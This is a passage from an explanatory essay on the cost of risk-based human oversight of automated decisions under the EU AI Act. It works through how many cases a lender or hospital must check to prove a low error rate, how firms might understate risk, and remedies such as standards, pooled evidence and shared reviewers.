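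Some systems don't need a specialist to check their results. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, also in Sánchez's review, software for detecting eye disease correctly identified 87.2% of those who had it and 90.7% of those who didn't. If clinics send only patients with a positive result to an eye doctor, they save most of the specialist's time. The software wrongly clears the other 12.8% of patients with the disease, and nobody looks at their images again.

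Deferral also makes staffing less predictable. If a recession doubles the applications above the threshold, the lender with 100,000 decisions needs 1,000 hours of review instead of 500. If it can't find more staff, it may raise the threshold or shorten each review just when mistakes are more common.

### Measuring risk is a fixed cost

All these methods require a firm to know how often its system is wrong. Finding out costs a small firm about as much as a large one, which is the main objection to scaling oversight by risk.

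If a system is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a firm must check enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 300 error-free cases for an error rate of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. These numbers hardly depend on how many decisions the firm makes, so a lender with 2,000 decisions a year would need 18 months of cases to reach 3,000.

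Suppose a specialist needs ten minutes, which costs €5.33, to establish the right answer in each case. The table compares the cost of checking with what each lender saves in a year by reviewing only a tenth of its decisions.

| | 2,000 decisions a year | 100,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving from selective review | €2,880 | €144,000 |
| Checking 300 cases | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| Checking 3,000 cases | €16,000 | €16,000 |

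The larger check costs the small lender more than five years of savings and the large lender about six weeks' worth. If a lender has to repeat the check every year, selective review saves money only above about 11,000 decisions a year. A small lender might as well have someone review every decision, which costs only €3,200 a year. Scaling by risk could therefore help large firms most, even though the review threshold is the same for everyone.

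A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is only 22%. After one error, the firm needs about 475 cases in total to show that the rate is below 1%. A large firm can keep checking, but a small one may run out of cases.

The number of cases needed also rises with the harm an error can do. If each error does €400 of harm, a lender that wants to leave some decisions unreviewed has to show that its error rate is below 0.8%, which takes about 375 error-free cases. If each error does €4,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.08% and the lender needs about 3,750. Firms can therefore most easily prove that review is unnecessary where mistakes do the least harm. In MASAI, an extreme example, the researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women, because fewer than two in every 1,000 develop an interval cancer and they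 had to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

Software updates can make the evidence obsolete. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The newer version looks better, but a hospital that based its second-reading rule on the old scores would have to check whether the rule still works.

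### Wrong scores and harms without a price

A risk score is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate, so that about two in every 100 cases with a 2% score turn out to be wrong. A score that is too low does more damage in selective review than in full review, because nobody checks the case again. If the large lender's risk scores were no better than chance, the riskiest tenth of its decisions would contain only 100 of the 1,000 errors. Reviewers who checked only that tenth would catch 50 errors, compared with 500 under full review. Applicants would lose €180,000, while the lender would save €144,000.

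This can happen with products already in use. Sánchez describes a system hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did poorly when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it rated the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A firm can look for such failures by checking a random sample of the cases it would otherwise not review. If the large lender samples 1% of them, it examines 900 cases for €1,440. At that rate, the small lender would examine only 18, too few to reveal failures unless they were very common.

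In lending, even a large sample may not show who was wrongly refused. The MASAI researchers could find missed cancers in a medical registry, but a lender would have to grant some loans that its system had refused and wait to see whether the borrowers repaid. It would lose money on those who didn't, so measuring risk properly would cost far more than the reviewers' time.

The harm in the formula is just as hard to measure. Suppose a lender estimates the harm of a wrongful refusal at 2% of the loan. For a €20,000 loan, that is €400 and the threshold is 0.8%. For a €500 loan, it is €10 and the threshold is 32%, so the lender would hardly ever review a refusal. Measuring harm only in money therefore gives the least protection to people who ask for small loans, even though someone asking for €500 may need it to repair the car they drive to work.

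Discrimination is another problem, because an overall error rate of 0.5% can hide a 5% rate among a small group of applicants. Showing that the rate is below 1% in each of five groups takes 300 error-free cases per group, or 1,500 in total. For decisions like these, the law can set a minimum level of oversight that doesn't depend on the formula. The GDPR's right to human intervention sets such a minimum for many automated decisions, though only for people who ask for it.

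### Firms that choose a lower category

If lower risk means less work, firms have a reason to find that their risk is low. Yew and colleagues compare this to Chrysler's design of a 2001 car that counted as a light truck and so escaped the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. They suggest some firms might argue that their product is not an AI system at all. The Act's definition requires a system to run on machines with some independence from people, so a firm could add a person who formally makes the decisions and say the software only gives advice. This argument looks weak for a credit-scoring system, which calculates the score without human help. But it could succeed for some products, and the added person might do little to reduce the risk.

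Civil society groups in the Bertelsmann study also expect firms to exploit unclear categories. Interviewees said some companies are already delaying compliance because there are no authorities to enforce it, which puts conscientious competitors at a disadvantage. Other companies are more cautious than the law requires and avoid high-risk products altogether.

Small firms may also choose the wrong category by mistake. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that tell users which duties they have. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues tested eight questionnaire-based tools on six invented cases, including a system that screens job applicants' CVs. Many of the 48 reports didn't establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, and their advice often just restated the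 law. The researchers warn that the tools could give firms a false sense of compliance.

Understated risk is even harder to detect within a single use. If a lender lowers its estimate of the harm from €400 to €100, its threshold rises from 0.8% to 3.2% and its reviewers have much less to review. An authority that sees only the final list of reviewed cases wouldn't notice the change. Lenders would find this harder to do if they had to record the estimates and the threshold before they knew what review would cost.

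### Sharing the cost of measurement

Small firms could rely on standards instead of working out their own methods. A standard for human oversight could specify how many cases to test, how often to repeat the test and what level of harm to assume for common decisions. But following standards also takes money and time. Hacker and colleagues report that around 35 standards are in preparation, that a standard typically costs €100–300, and that companies expect to need at least 12 months to implement each one. They want free access to standards, and templates and practical guidelines for common products such as recruitment software. Germany's Federal Network Agency has run a free advice desk since July 2025.

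Regulatory sandboxes could let a firm test a review threshold under an authority's supervision. This would help the firm choose a sound method, but a lender with 2,000 decisions a year would still lack the 3,000 cases it needs.

The provider can get these cases more easily, since it may have many customers. The Act already requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a vendor spends €16,000 on checking 3,000 cases, the cost per customer is €160 with 100 customers but €3,200 with five, so this remedy favours established vendors. Interviewees in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's shorter white paper say that clients are already turning increasingly to large providers because they expect those providers' products to comply.

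A provider that tests its own system also has an interest in a good result, and a system that works for the provider's average customer may fail for a lender whose applicants are unusual, as the sepsis system did at another hospital. A lender could guard against this by checking another 300 cases of its own. Together with its share of the provider's test, this would cost the lender €1,760 in the first year, still less than the €2,880 that the small lender saves.

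Lenders that use the same product could also pool their evidence. If 100 of them each check 30 cases, they have 3,000 cases between them, and each again pays €160. The pool must cover the same version of the system and similar kinds of applicants. Even then, it could hide a serious problem at one lender, because a lender with an error rate of 5% would probably contribute only one or two errors, which the group might dismiss as chance. Each lender would also be tempted to let the others do the checking. MASAI avoided this problem because charities and the Swedish government paid for it, and any hospital can use the published results.

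Small deployers could share reviewers as well as evidence, as US hospitals already do when they send scans to remote-reading companies. If 40 lenders each make 2,000 decisions a year and review a tenth of them, they have 8,000 reviews in total. At three minutes each, these take 400 hours, about a fifth of a full-time job, whereas a single lender would need a reviewer for only ten hours a year. If 2% of the reviews are tests with known mistakes, a shared service has 160 test cases a year for measuring how well its reviewers catch mistakes, compared with four for a single lender.

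A shared service is probably the most useful of these remedies for a small lender, since it reduces the cost of idle reviewers and of checking their work. But the lender has to let an outsider reverse its decisions about its own money. If the lender keeps the final decision, the reviewer may lack the authority that Article 26 requires.
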